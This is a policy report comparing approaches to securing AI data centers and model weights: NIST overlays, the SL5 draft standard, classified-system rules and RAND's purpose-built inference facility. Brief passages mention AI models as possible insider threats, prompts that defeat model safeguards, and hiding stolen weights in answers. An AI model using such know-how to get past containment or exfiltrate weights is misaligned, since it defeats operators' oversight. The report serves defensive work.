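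Some entries concern the method of assessment. Auditors traditionally examine a system as it is on a given day, but an AI data center may constantly update its models and move its data. Guo and Tomlinson therefore want automatic, real-time logs at every point where data are handled, and a record that traces the data from their arrival to their effect on the weights. Collecting all this without slowing the machines would be difficult, and it would be a large change from how assessors usually check a baseline.

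The draft's solutions are mostly familiar. Operators should log users' requests and the model's answers, check every user and device continuously, and use hardware that can verify software before it runs. A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. The draft describes these measures in general terms and does not tie them to numbered controls or fill in any of the controls' blanks. An assessor could not yet test a data center against the draft, which NIST presents as groundwork for later guidelines.

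The largest omission is everything around the computers, including the building, power, cooling, staff, and suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson list disloyal insiders and tampered hardware as threats but leave the full treatment to the related project. The supercomputer overlay changed these areas least, so NIST has less of its own earlier work to adapt.

NIST discussed some of them that month at *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), a workshop it organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program. The agenda had separate sessions on facilities and supply chains. Speakers also presented a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 overlay, and "AI705", an overlay on the construction rules for SCIFs. CAISI spoke about a framework for an AI data center security standard. NIST may therefore take its building rules from those for classified facilities, even if it continues to use the general catalog for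 computers.

Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. By early December, NIST appeared to have published neither a revised version nor the comments. The draft is voluntary for private companies but may become mandatory in practice. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal analysis, notes that earlier NIST publications became contract terms. For example, federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP require contractors to follow SP 800-53. It also finds that the draft describes security as a duty shared by operators, customers and model owners, but gives operators more of the work.

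### Overlays for AI systems

Several other federal projects have similar names but protect something else. The closest is Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), a series of SP 800-53 overlays. NIST renamed it COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the series will cover five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

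Most of these overlays are for organizations that use AI rather than the owners of the buildings where it runs. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an outline of the predictive AI overlay. Its two examples are a company that predicts when its machines will need repair and a company that screens job applicants' resumes. The overlay for developers will likely be the most relevant to model weights, but NIST plans to release it after the overlays on predictive and generative AI.

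The outline provides some evidence that the catalog's wording suits AI. In its table of 11 sample controls, NIST did not mark any of the requirements themselves for change. It planned to expand the discussion of all 11 and to recommend values for the blanks in one. For example, the new discussion under "Least Privilege" would apply access limits to models and data pipelines as well as to people. These examples come from an unfinished document about fairly ordinary uses of AI, so they provide little evidence about the controls a frontier developer would need.

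The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less specific. It is based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists outcomes that an organization should achieve rather than controls. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes three areas of focus: protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each part of the framework. The profile can help a company decide what to work on first, but an assessor would still need controls to test.

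The Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is for people who must take a military AI system through the department's usual process of choosing controls, assessing them and approving the system. Like COSAiS, it mainly covers AI systems and does not replace rules for the sites that house them.

In Europe, the standards body ETSI has written a separate specification for the computing platforms that run AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the specification requires isolation between users who share an accelerator, among other measures.

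### Attackers the baselines leave out

The main objection to this approach is that NIST's baselines do not address insiders or advanced state attackers, the threats AI developers worry about most. FAI recommends starting from these baselines even though its own description of the threat includes both groups.

FAI would start from the high baseline, while NIST used the moderate one for supercomputers and assumes it for COSAiS. The high baseline has 83 more controls and enhancements than the moderate one. Among the additions, myctrl.tools lists monitoring accounts for unusual use and controlling the flow of encrypted information, both of which could help catch someone stealing weights. NIST has asked for comments on its COSAiS assumption and may revise it.

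Supporters reply that organizations can stack overlays. In the COSAiS outline, NIST expects organizations with several kinds of AI to use several overlays together. A developer could start from the high baseline, add an overlay for AI data centers and then add others to protect against insiders and state attackers. The government already does something similar in Impact Level 6, its requirements for Secret information in the cloud.

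The catalog also includes stronger controls than any baseline uses. SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is meant to stop data from leaving without permission, which is what a developer wants for its weights. Neither the moderate nor the high baseline includes it, but NIST selected it for the COSAiS outline. So the catalog is not necessarily as weak against states as the baselines are, and an overlay can add controls that they omit.

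Stacked layers can conflict. This would happen if a developer combined the supercomputer overlay, which allows unencrypted internal traffic, with one that forbids it. A stack for AI data centers would need a rule for settling such conflicts, like the one in Impact Level 6. Someone would also have to judge whether the finished stack could stop a given attacker. Passing every control would not show this, because NIST chose the baselines according to how much harm a breach would cause.

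This route may not be quick either. NIST first hoped to publish a draft COSAiS overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. It later moved the target to between April and June 2026, but in late October the newest document on the project's page was still the January outline. For supercomputers, 27 months passed between the description of the zones and the final overlay. If the work on AI data centers takes as long from the July draft, the final overlay will arrive in October 2028.

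Developers can apply the high baseline and FAI's other recommendations now. But a company that expects attacks that states treat as a top priority would need so many additional layers that its rules would resemble those for classified systems, and it might save time by starting from those.

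## The case for starting from the rules for classified systems

Governments have spent decades protecting secrets from the most capable foreign intelligence services. Their rules for classified systems cover insider threats and leaking signals at length, while general standards treat them briefly or leave them out. Supporters of this approach think an AI developer with the same enemies should start with those rules, keep what works and change what does not fit. Luis Cosio, who helped write the draft SL5 standard, wrote on the forum Hacker News that if a model's weights could enable catastrophic harm, a company should treat them "like top-tier secrets".

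As many of RAND's experts noted, most of the best-resourced state attacks stay secret, so a company that adds protections to a general baseline has to guess which protections matter. The agencies behind the classified rules have seen more of these attacks and have probably carried out some of their own. A developer can follow their rules on shielding a room, for example, without learning which operation prompted them.

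Private companies already work under some of these rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a separate Secret Region approved at Impact Level 6 (IL6). But the government owns the information in such a cloud and checks how the company protects it. An AI developer would be guarding its own property, and nobody would have to approve its protections.

Some supporters want the government's help as well as its rules. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, proposes that the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using methods that commercial testers cannot match. The government would also share anti-tamper technology it has so far kept to itself. The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites and then full-scale ones, at a cost of tens of billions of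 dollars. Nevo judges that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. That includes the government's own facilities, so developers could not solve the problem by moving into one.

### The draft SL5 standard

The main proposal of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, describes the group as one of its projects. Thiergart (2025), in the conference talk *Security*, put the group at around 40 people in May 2025. It has since grown, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*, describe a technical group of 100 that includes security engineers from leading AI companies, government specialists and staff from firms that rent out data center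 space. Senior security managers from the AI industry advise on direction. Six people wrote the standard, including Lisa Thiergart, who leads the effort, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive.

The draft is designed to defend against OC5, RAND's highest class of attacker, which has 1,000 experts and a billion-dollar budget. The goal is for AI companies to be able to withstand such an attacker by 2028 or 2029. Companies would not have to operate at SL5 all the time, but they would prepare in advance so that they could switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

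A company can change passwords and permissions within six months, but building a shielded hall takes longer. Chip makers need even more notice, because they have to include security features before they finalize a design. The first version of the standard therefore covers only measures with long lead times, in five areas: networks, buildings, machines, staff and supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues list 43 controls from 10 families and say that SL5 will need many more, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

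The standard is written as an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalog for three reasons. High-security organizations already use the catalog, companies that follow it can adopt an overlay more easily, and readers can see what is new without reading through everything that stays the same. This approach therefore shares a vocabulary with the one based on general federal baselines, but the two differ in how many layers they put between the catalog and the AI data center.

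As of early December, the latest version of the document that appeared to be public was 0.1, dated March 2026 and updated on June 4. A MATS advertisement for research fellows, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, lists the next version among the work to be done. The draft has at least reached the relevant officials. Thiergart presented it at NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026), where an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issues the rules for SCIFs, gave the opening remarks.

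### The layers of Impact Level 6

Thiergart and colleagues intend the complete standard to build on IL6. The stack of documents behind IL6 has five layers:

1. SP 800-53 supplies the controls.
2. FedRAMP High selects controls for commercial clouds that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It also fills in many of the blanks, so that cloud companies cannot each choose their own values.
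3. CNSSI 1253 does the same job for national security systems. Unlike the federal baselines, it keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. An owner can therefore choose strict controls for secrecy without taking on equally strict ones for availability.
4. The Classified Information Overlay adjusts the selection for systems that hold classified information.
5. FedRAMP+ contains the Defense Department's own additions for cloud companies.

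IL6 also requires the cloud to run on dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified information, according to STIG Viewer's *V-259887* (2025), a copy of one of the department's requirements. Passing the lower layers does not guarantee approval, because a company with FedRAMP High must still meet extra requirements and undergo a further assessment, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*.

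Layering one standard on another can save work. The audit firm Schellman reports that a cloud company seeking authorization at Impact Level 4, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, can build on its existing FedRAMP authorization and add the missing controls. A developer that already meets FedRAMP High could approach SL5 the same way, at least in theory.

The rules on cryptography show how the layers interact. Control SC-13 in the catalog requires an organization to decide where it needs cryptography and what kind. FedRAMP limits the choice to products validated under a federal standard, and CNSSI 1253 calls for such products in every component that supports them. The SL5 draft goes further, requiring devices that encrypt traffic between sites to meet at least Level 3 of the four in FIPS 140-3.

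Government agencies and their contractors can use even stronger devices, which the NSA certifies as "Type 1". An AI company without a government contract can't get these, so the draft instead puts two encryptors from different suppliers in a row, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. This "Rule of Two" comes from the NSA's program for protecting classified information with commercial products. Here the approach works as its supporters hope, because the government had already found a way to use equipment that anyone can buy, and the draft could copy it.

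IL6 alone would not be enough for SL5 because it only covers information up to Secret, while RAND's benchmark for SL5 is protection equivalent to that for Top Secret intelligence. The draft therefore adds the construction rules for SCIFs. Cosio is also working on AI705, the separate overlay on those rules.

Version 0.1 does not yet include a control-by-control mapping between SL5 and IL6, although the authors promise one in future revisions. Without it, a developer cannot tell which IL6 controls apply unchanged, which ones SL5 replaces and which ones make no sense for a company with no government customer. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online prototype, gives an idea of the plan. It offers a basic version of SL5 plus optional overlays for companies that want to treat their AI as a possible insider threat or that distrust their construction firms. Two more options are still labeled as placeholders.

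The mapping will also need updating, because the layers change separately. The Defense Department published a new version of its cloud requirements in December 2025, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026). The SL5 draft cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, although a 2022 edition is based on the current version of the NIST catalog.

### What the draft keeps and what it changes

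Thiergart and colleagues do not sort their requirements by origin, but most fit into one of four categories. Each row of the table compares the substance of one NIST control with the SL5 guidance on it.

| Treatment | Requirements in the draft | Example: the NIST control | Example: the SL5 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken over unchanged | Construction rules for secure rooms; limits on leaking signals; NIST's guide to supply chain risk | PE-19(1): follow national policies on emissions, according to the information's category or classification | Follow the government's existing TEMPEST rules in secure areas |
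| Tightened | Protected cables; two encryptors on links between sites; no network connections to the outside | SC-8(5): use a protected distribution system, which makes cables hard to reach, to prevent disclosure or detect changes | Protect all cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted |
| Reinterpreted for AI | Malicious code; unsanctioned information; identity checks on devices, applied to accelerators | SI-3: detect and remove malicious code where it enters or leaves a system | Treat poisoned training data, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, as malicious code |
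| Without precedent | A cap on outgoing data based on the model's size; checks that approved chip operations cannot together leak data | SC-7(10): prevent information from leaving without permission, and test this at chosen intervals | Limit the enclave's outgoing data in hardware, so that copying the weights would take too long |

A requirement that the draft adopts unchanged can still depend on a decision the government normally makes. PE-19(1), for example, bases protection on the category or classification of the information. Model weights have no classification unless the government gives them one, so a developer can't determine from the NIST text alone which emissions rules apply. The draft names the rules and the areas where they apply.

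The rule on cables is one example of how the draft tightens ordinary SCIF rules, which require a protected distribution system only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires one for encrypted traffic too, including traffic between buildings, so an attacker would have to get past hardened, alarmed conduits as well as the encryption. This may be affordable on a single campus but would cost far more over long distances, which is one reason for a company to keep its protected models in few places.

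Reinterpreting an existing control can make a new problem look more familiar than it is. Antivirus software can recognize known malicious programs, and assessors know how to test it. No comparable tool reliably detects poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that robust detection is still an open research problem and that the best available defenses are not enough against sophisticated adversaries. A developer could therefore implement SI-3 as the draft describes and still train on poisoned data.

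The cap on outgoing data is different again. NIST's discussion of SC-7(10) lists many techniques against data theft, such as watching for unusual traffic and looking for hidden messages, but these mostly depend on recognizing a theft. Because the weights are so large, the cap would work even if nobody noticed the theft. The closest older device is hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, which is too strict for a model that has to send out answers.

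Ten of the draft's 43 controls mostly refer the reader to NIST's existing guide on supply chain risk, SP 800-161. Eleven set requirements for AI accelerators, and five deal with harmful content in data. Those last 16 have few direct equivalents in the rules for classified systems, so more than a third of the draft is largely new. That share would be smaller in the complete standard, since the authors plan to add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines.

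### The SL5 Network and the weight enclaves

The draft departs most from the usual classified model in its network layout. It puts all SL5 work on a private network, the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the outside. One or more weight enclaves within this network hold the protected models. The network and the enclaves are both in secure areas built to SCIF standards, which the draft calls Red Zones.

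| | SL5 Network outside the enclaves | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Lower-risk models | Protected models |
| Work | Writing code, prototyping and experiments, including those that protected models design | Training, running, fine-tuning and studying the inside of protected models |
| Software | Code without full human review may run in confined environments | Only tested and signed code; no interactive programming |
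| Location | May cover several sites | A single facility |
| Connections | Encrypted links between sites | A restricted link to the rest of the SL5 Network; none to other enclaves |

A researcher with an idea for a better training method would write the code on the SL5 Network and try it on a small, lower-risk model. Mistakes there would do limited damage because the protected weights are elsewhere. If the method looked promising, the code would go through testing and receive a cryptographic signature before anyone could run it in an enclave. The results would return through the restricted link, preferably in condensed form.

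The same arrangement applies when the researcher is an AI model. A protected model in the enclave could plan an experiment and send the plan out for less capable models on the SL5 Network to carry out. The draft gives this kind of automated research as a main reason for allowing code that no human has fully reviewed. Allowing such code would be unusual in a classified system, where officials normally approve software before it runs.

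The enclaves have a restricted network link because code has to get in and answers have to get out. The security of the design therefore depends on this link, particularly on the hardware cap on outgoing data. The authors call the enclaves "air-gapped", although that term usually means no network connection at all.

An enclave could take up most of a data center, because it would have to hold all the accelerators for a large training run, in racks that should, under the draft, be shielded to keep signals from leaking. The looser rules might apply to only a small part of the site.

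The design would also make it hard for a company to train one model across several sites, as some now do. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. Transfers over the cap must travel on encrypted drives under guard. This is practical for moving a finished model but far too slow for accelerators that exchange gradients throughout a run. The authors list multi-site training as an open question.

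This layout leaves little room for serving customers. The SL5 Network has no public connections, and MATS says SL5 is meant to protect companies' "core internal operations". In the 2025 talk, Thiergart asked whether a company could still serve a model at SL5 at all. On Hacker News, another user objected to Cosio that locking up the weights is futile if attackers can still query the model. Cosio replied that the group was testing very narrow channels for questions and answers, such as serial or optical links, for future models far more dangerous than today's. For now, a company that sold access to its best model could use this layout to protect its unreleased models but would need another arrangement for the one on sale.

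### Why AI companies cannot simply copy government practice

The two-layer network is mainly a response to how AI researchers work. They run many small experiments, change the code after each one and often do not know in advance which data or software they will need. Classified systems usually suit work in which software stays the same long enough for someone to approve it. If researchers had to wait for approval before each experiment, a company could fall behind its competitors and might then abandon the stricter rules.

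Thiergart sees several other obstacles:

- Many of the technical staff at leading AI companies are not US citizens, and the companies could not replace them.
- US security clearances take too long for companies that hire quickly.
- Strict compartments for information would cost too much productivity.
- Few leading engineers would move to a remote desert site to work next to the machines.

Thiergart adds that there is too little time to bring the whole supply chain to the United States, and concludes that we should reuse the government's existing capacities, "adapt them where we can, build novel solutions where we must". The draft applies this approach to staff vetting, which companies would do themselves under a five-level scheme. It admits that private vetting has limits and that companies may eventually need the government's help.

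The government could shorten the delay in clearances, which comes from how it runs the process. Nevo asks for faster clearances for key industry staff so that agencies can share secret warnings with them. Limits on who knows what, by contrast, are part of how classified programs contain the damage from a spy. A company that drops these limits to keep research fast gives up some of the protection that made the classified rules attractive. RAND's later work on protecting ideas instead recommends strict compartments at its highest level.

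The evidence that classified practice slows AI research too much is also limited. Thiergart's figures and judgments come from conversations with the companies, which have an interest in avoiding costly rules. US nuclear weapons laboratories have run some of the world's largest supercomputers on classified networks for decades, so advanced computing research is possible under such conditions. But their scientists hold clearances and do not compete with companies that release a new model every few months.

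Trials may provide better evidence. According to MATS, the Task Force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies, and it wants researchers to measure how working behind an air gap affects productivity. Companies will have less reason to reject the stricter rules if the loss is small, but if it is large, they could build everything the draft requires and still hesitate to use it.

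## The case for designing AI facilities anew with high-assurance engineering

The federal baselines and the classified rules mostly add requirements to general-purpose computers. A third group of specialists would instead design the facility from scratch. They think it should do one small job, keep its parts strictly separate and come with mathematical proof that the most important parts work as specified. Engineers already use this approach, called high-assurance engineering, where a failure could kill people or reveal state secrets, as in aircraft controls and cryptographic devices.

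The main argument for a new design is that existing systems are complex. An ordinary AI server runs a model on top of a serving program, drivers, an operating system and several kinds of firmware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a field-wide research agenda, reports that even the most advanced confidential computing depends on dozens of components. A flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

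Suppose a server has 40 components, and each has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can use. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. With five components, the chance falls to about 10 percent. A new control may make one component safer, but it is often more software with its own flaws.

Researchers at the University of Maryland recently found flaws of this kind in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reports that their testing tool sent many overlapping requests and uncovered 16 vulnerabilities, ten of which the programs' developers confirmed. In some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. The failures occurred only when several valid requests ran at once, so a facility could avoid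 them by handling one request at a time, though its expensive chips would do less work. Brachfeld does not mention any exposed model weights, so the findings support the point about complexity more than the point about theft.

RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) explains that AI also speeds up the search for software flaws, for both attackers and defenders. This is another reason to prefer systems with little software to search.

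The argument for designing AI facilities anew applies mainly to defending against the strongest attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) uses 262 controls adapted from the NIST catalog to stop organized criminals and insiders, and RAND thinks companies could introduce them within six to 12 months. Three weeks earlier, the same RAND center published a very different plan for withstanding attacks by leading states.

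### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for inference, which means running trained models to answer requests, rather than for training new ones. RAND wants it to protect model weights, algorithms and users' data from theft and tampering.

The design divides the system into strict partitions, or realms, so that an intruder in one does not automatically reach the next. It uses data diodes, devices that pass data in only one direction. Messages between realms follow protocols that engineers have formally verified, meaning they have proved mathematically that the protocols meet their specifications.

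A simple facility of this kind might handle a request as follows:

1. A user's question reaches an intake realm, which holds no weights. Software there accepts plain text below a fixed length and discards everything else.
2. A diode carries the question into the realm that holds the model. Nothing can travel back along the same link.
3. The accelerators compute an answer and pass it to an output realm, where other software checks its format and length.
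4. A second diode carries the answer out.

An intruder who took over the intake realm could send the model bad questions but could not use that link to read its weights.

RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit". Designers start from the facility's purpose and work down to the hardware, including only the features the purpose requires. For example, if the facility is used only to answer written questions, its machines may not need remote login, so the designers can omit the software and network ports for it. An ordinary server comes with these features, and a security control requires the operator to switch them off. RAND reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance.

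*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 slide deck by Steve Comer of RAND and William Young, a consultant, shows how designers can reach such decisions. Comer and Young used STPA, a method that safety engineers at MIT developed to prevent accidents. It starts from the losses to avoid, such as a stolen model, rather than from a list of threats. The team listed the steps that a data center performs, aggressively removed unnecessary ones and defined what each remaining controller must do. Then they refined the result and repeated the process.

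Comer and Young ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs, few people on site and an intermittent service that tolerates delay. They do not name RAND's design in their slides, but these choices closely match the limits RAND later gave for it. They also concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has "limited upside".

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its facility unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency that wants a model to analyze secret reports could probably accept a slow, isolated service. The design seems less suited to emergency response, where a service as intermittent as the one in the slides might not answer in time.

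In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It now says engineers can build these facilities with proven technologies, and the narrower purpose probably explains much of the change. But RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so its claim is based on analysis, not yet on a working site that a hostile team has tried to break into.

### One-way links and zones

A typical data diode uses a single optical fiber to connect a light source on one side to a light sensor on the other. The receiving side has no light source, so it cannot send anything back, whatever software an intruder runs there. A firewall can also block return traffic, but it relies on software rules that an attacker may be able to change or bypass.

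The drawback is that a diode blocks the delivery confirmations that most network protocols require from the receiver. The sending side has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes, and it still cannot confirm that a message arrived.

US nuclear plants use one-way links as part of a layered defense. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes five levels:

- Level 4: safety and control systems
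- Level 3: the network that collects data from them
- Level 2: the site's office network
- Level 1: the corporate network
- Level 0: the internet

Data may flow only outward from Level 4 to Level 3, and from Level 3 to Level 2. An engineer in the office can therefore read a pump's temperature but cannot send the pump a command.

That arrangement protects integrity and availability rather than secrecy, since little harm follows if an outsider learns a pump's temperature. An AI developer that wants to keep its weights secret needs the links to point the other way, so that data can enter but not leave. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose a terminal that runs the model itself, receives data by broadcast or through a diode, and has no return path to any external network. They argue formally that this design reduces the threats the terminal faces, and they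 have applied for a patent on parts of it.

Such a terminal works for someone sitting in front of it, but a data center with remote users has to send answers out. An outward diode for those answers could also carry stolen weights disguised as them. Two diodes force incoming and outgoing traffic through separate checks, but the facility still needs to limit how much data leaves.

IEC 62443, the standard for industrial control systems, divides a system more flexibly. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and treats the communication channels between zones as conduits with their own requirements. The owner then sets a target security level for each zone and conduit and adds protection where the equipment falls short of that level. A conduit might allow one type of message from one named controller and block everything else.

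Zones limit how far an intruder can spread from a weak device. They provide a weaker guarantee than a diode because the conduits between zones can carry traffic both ways and may depend on ordinary firewalls. The realms in RAND's design resemble zones but use diodes and verified protocols instead of ordinary conduits.

### What a proof guarantees

To verify a program formally, engineers write a precise specification, such as "no message longer than 4,000 characters leaves the output realm". They construct a proof that the program always meets it, and a computer checks the proof. Testing covers only the cases that someone tries. Even a 32-byte message has 2^256 possible values, far too many to test, but a proof can cover all of them.

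The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers reserved their top class, A1, for systems with a formally verified design, and the highest assurance level in Common Criteria also requires formal methods. Few general-purpose computer systems reached A1. The work was slow, and buyers often preferred newer commercial products. Even in 2009, when researchers verified the seL4 operating system kernel, the proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

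The method has since spread. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* describes how Amazon scientist Byron Cook led its application to AWS's distributed systems. Gekker and colleagues think AI coding agents may make verification cheap enough to use in many more parts of a data center. They suggest, for example, network equipment with a proven limit on how much any machine or AI agent can upload. If they are right, cost, the main historical objection to high-assurance systems, will matter less.

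Even with cheaper labor, a proof covers only what the specification states and usually assumes that the hardware works as described. The 4,000-character rule, for example, would not stop an intruder from hiding pieces of the weights in the wording of short answers. Engineers also cannot prove that a model's answers reveal nothing about its weights, because every useful answer depends on the weights. At best, they can prove an upper bound on how much information gets out.

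For similar reasons, a proof about the facility does not cover the model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes modern AI as nondeterministic and suggests that formal methods could provide guaranteed boundaries on it. Such a boundary may hold even if the AI inside it behaves unpredictably.

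### Power and cooling controls

An attacker who cannot reach the weights may still be able to stop the machines through the power and cooling controls. Guo and Tomlinson do not address these controls, but the industrial and nuclear rules apply to them almost directly.

Operators have little time to react when an AI rack's cooling fails. Racks of AI accelerators draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and those above 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Suppose the cooling fails in a 100-kilowatt rack with 50 liters of water in its cooling loop. The water would warm by about half a degree Celsius per second, so the rack would have to shut down within about a minute.

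An owner who followed IEC 62443 might put the pumps and chillers in one zone, and the switchgear, batteries and generators in another. Emergency cut-offs would have their own zone, so that an intruder who took over the ordinary controls could not disable them. As in a nuclear plant, one-way data diodes could send temperatures and alarms out to the monitoring staff without letting commands in. Suppliers often want remote access for maintenance, but under these rules their technicians would have to come to the site.

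AI training makes this harder. Thousands of accelerators start and pause together, so a site's power demand can swing sharply. Operators may want the scheduling software to warn the power system in advance, but an outward diode would block the warning. The owner could add a narrow conduit that carries only the load forecast, with local controllers that reject any value outside a safe range.

Zones are less useful if equipment arrives already compromised. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, warns that attackers may tamper with cooling or power systems before installation. A zone can stop a sabotaged chiller from affecting the generators, but the chiller itself may still fail. Software boundaries also give no protection against physical attacks, such as Iran's March 2026 attack on two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, which Help Net Security describes.

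TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, covers an investigation by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone claimed that one act of sabotage costing as little as $20,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. It redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The investigation also supports designing security in from the start. Edouard Harris, one of its authors, told TIME that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets" because nobody could retrofit them to the necessary level of security. IAPS likewise finds that building security features in early is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. Companies are building new sites now, so each year of delay adds to the number that will be hard to fix.

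### Secure weight modules

The accelerator is the hardest part to design anew. Formally verifying an ordinary AI chip is probably impractical because it has billions of transistors and a complicated internal design. A facility opened today would therefore have to confine ordinary accelerators behind its partitions.

Gekker and colleagues propose a replacement, the secure weight module. This sealed device would store a model's weights and perform all computation on them internally. It would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, only fixed circuits for the operations that inference requires. The chip's memory would have one section for the weights, which the owner could write only once, and another for questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed pathways would keep the weights out of the second section. An independent monitor would watch for invalid operations,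 and the device would erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

Today's hardware security modules, which guard cryptographic keys, perform fairly simple calculations, whereas a weight module would need the power of a full GPU. Its makers would have to solve several problems:

- **Tampering.** FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for cryptographic hardware, does not explicitly cover attacks by states. Leading firms estimate that adequate protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.
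- **Speed.** Gekker and colleagues suggest a performance loss of less than 10 percent as a target.
- **Answers.** Even a perfect module would give out answers that someone could use to train an imitation. Cryptographers spent decades making the outputs of key-storage devices safe, and no comparable research exists for AI.
- **Keys.** Someone has to create and hold the keys that encrypt the weights and prove that a module is genuine. With today's chips, that role usually falls to the manufacturer.

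Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. The experts they consulted ranked it eighth in importance among possible projects but did not place it among the ten most cost-effective. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the paper, also led RAND's 2024 report, which called for a similar device at SL5, so the proposal is not an independent endorsement of the idea.

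### Serving, training and research

The high-assurance approach works best when the job is small and stays the same. The table compares some of the choices in Comer and Young's analysis with three kinds of AI work.

| Design choice | Serving a finished model | A large training run | Daily research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | Works until the owner replaces the model | Possible once the code is final, but engineers may need to fix problems during the run | Conflicts with constant changes to the code |
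| No ordinary networking | Questions and answers are small enough for narrow links | Training data can enter on drives or through a diode, but staff outside see little of the run | Researchers need quick access to code, data and results |
| Special-purpose equipment | Inference needs a limited set of operations | The chips must change the weights and exchange gradients quickly | New ideas may need operations that nobody planned for |
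| Few people on site | Spare machines can cover some failures | Frequent hardware failures need technicians | Possible only if researchers can work remotely |

Serving models suits this design best, although fixed software conflicts with one of the most basic federal controls. SI-2, "Flaw Remediation", appears in all three NIST baselines and requires an organization to install security updates within a period it sets. The owner of a sealed facility would have to tailor that control and persuade an official that isolation can replace fast patching. The owner would also need a safe way to bring in new models, because a facility that kept the same model for years would fall behind.

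A large training run could use parts of the design. A developer could test its code elsewhere, freeze it, and bring it and the training data into a partitioned site. But a secure weight module with write-once memory would not work for training, because each step changes the weights. The site would also need a much larger fabric and more maintenance than a small inference facility, so engineers would have more to verify.

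Daily research is the hardest part of the work to fit into a sealed building. According to Thiergart, some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues leaves more room for research by letting staff write and test code on a private network outside the weight enclaves. The resulting system is larger, changes more often, and is harder to prove secure. Neither this design nor a sealed building can contain everything a researcher knows.

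This creates a problem for RAND's facility too. A state that steals the weights during training does not need to attack the site that serves them. To protect the weights from such a state, a developer would have to secure the training site and every other copy to a similar level.

The facility could still be worth building for an agency whose questions are more sensitive than the model. If a military planner asked a widely available model about a secret operation, an enemy would gain more from seeing the planner's questions and the model's answers than from stealing the weights. The facility could keep the questions and answers secret and protect the answers from tampering.

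## The case that meeting a standard will not stop a leading state

The federal baselines, the classified rules and the purpose-built designs all rest on the assumption that a company that meets demanding enough requirements can stop a leading state, or at least slow it down. Some skeptics think a private company cannot stop a determined state from stealing a file the company uses every day. Others think compliance produces more paperwork than security and would slow research by more than the protection is worth.

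In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls people who hold either view "security doomers". He disagrees with them but considers their position reasonable and sets out their arguments at length.

### Why a state may get in anyway

An attacker can choose among many ways in and needs only one to work, while the defender has to watch all of them for years as its own staff keep using what it protects. According to Brundage, this is particularly hard for AI companies because they depend on code, data and hardware from many suppliers and change their systems constantly. Some employees may be spies or under outside pressure, and even loyal ones get annoyed when the company asks them to use a work phone.

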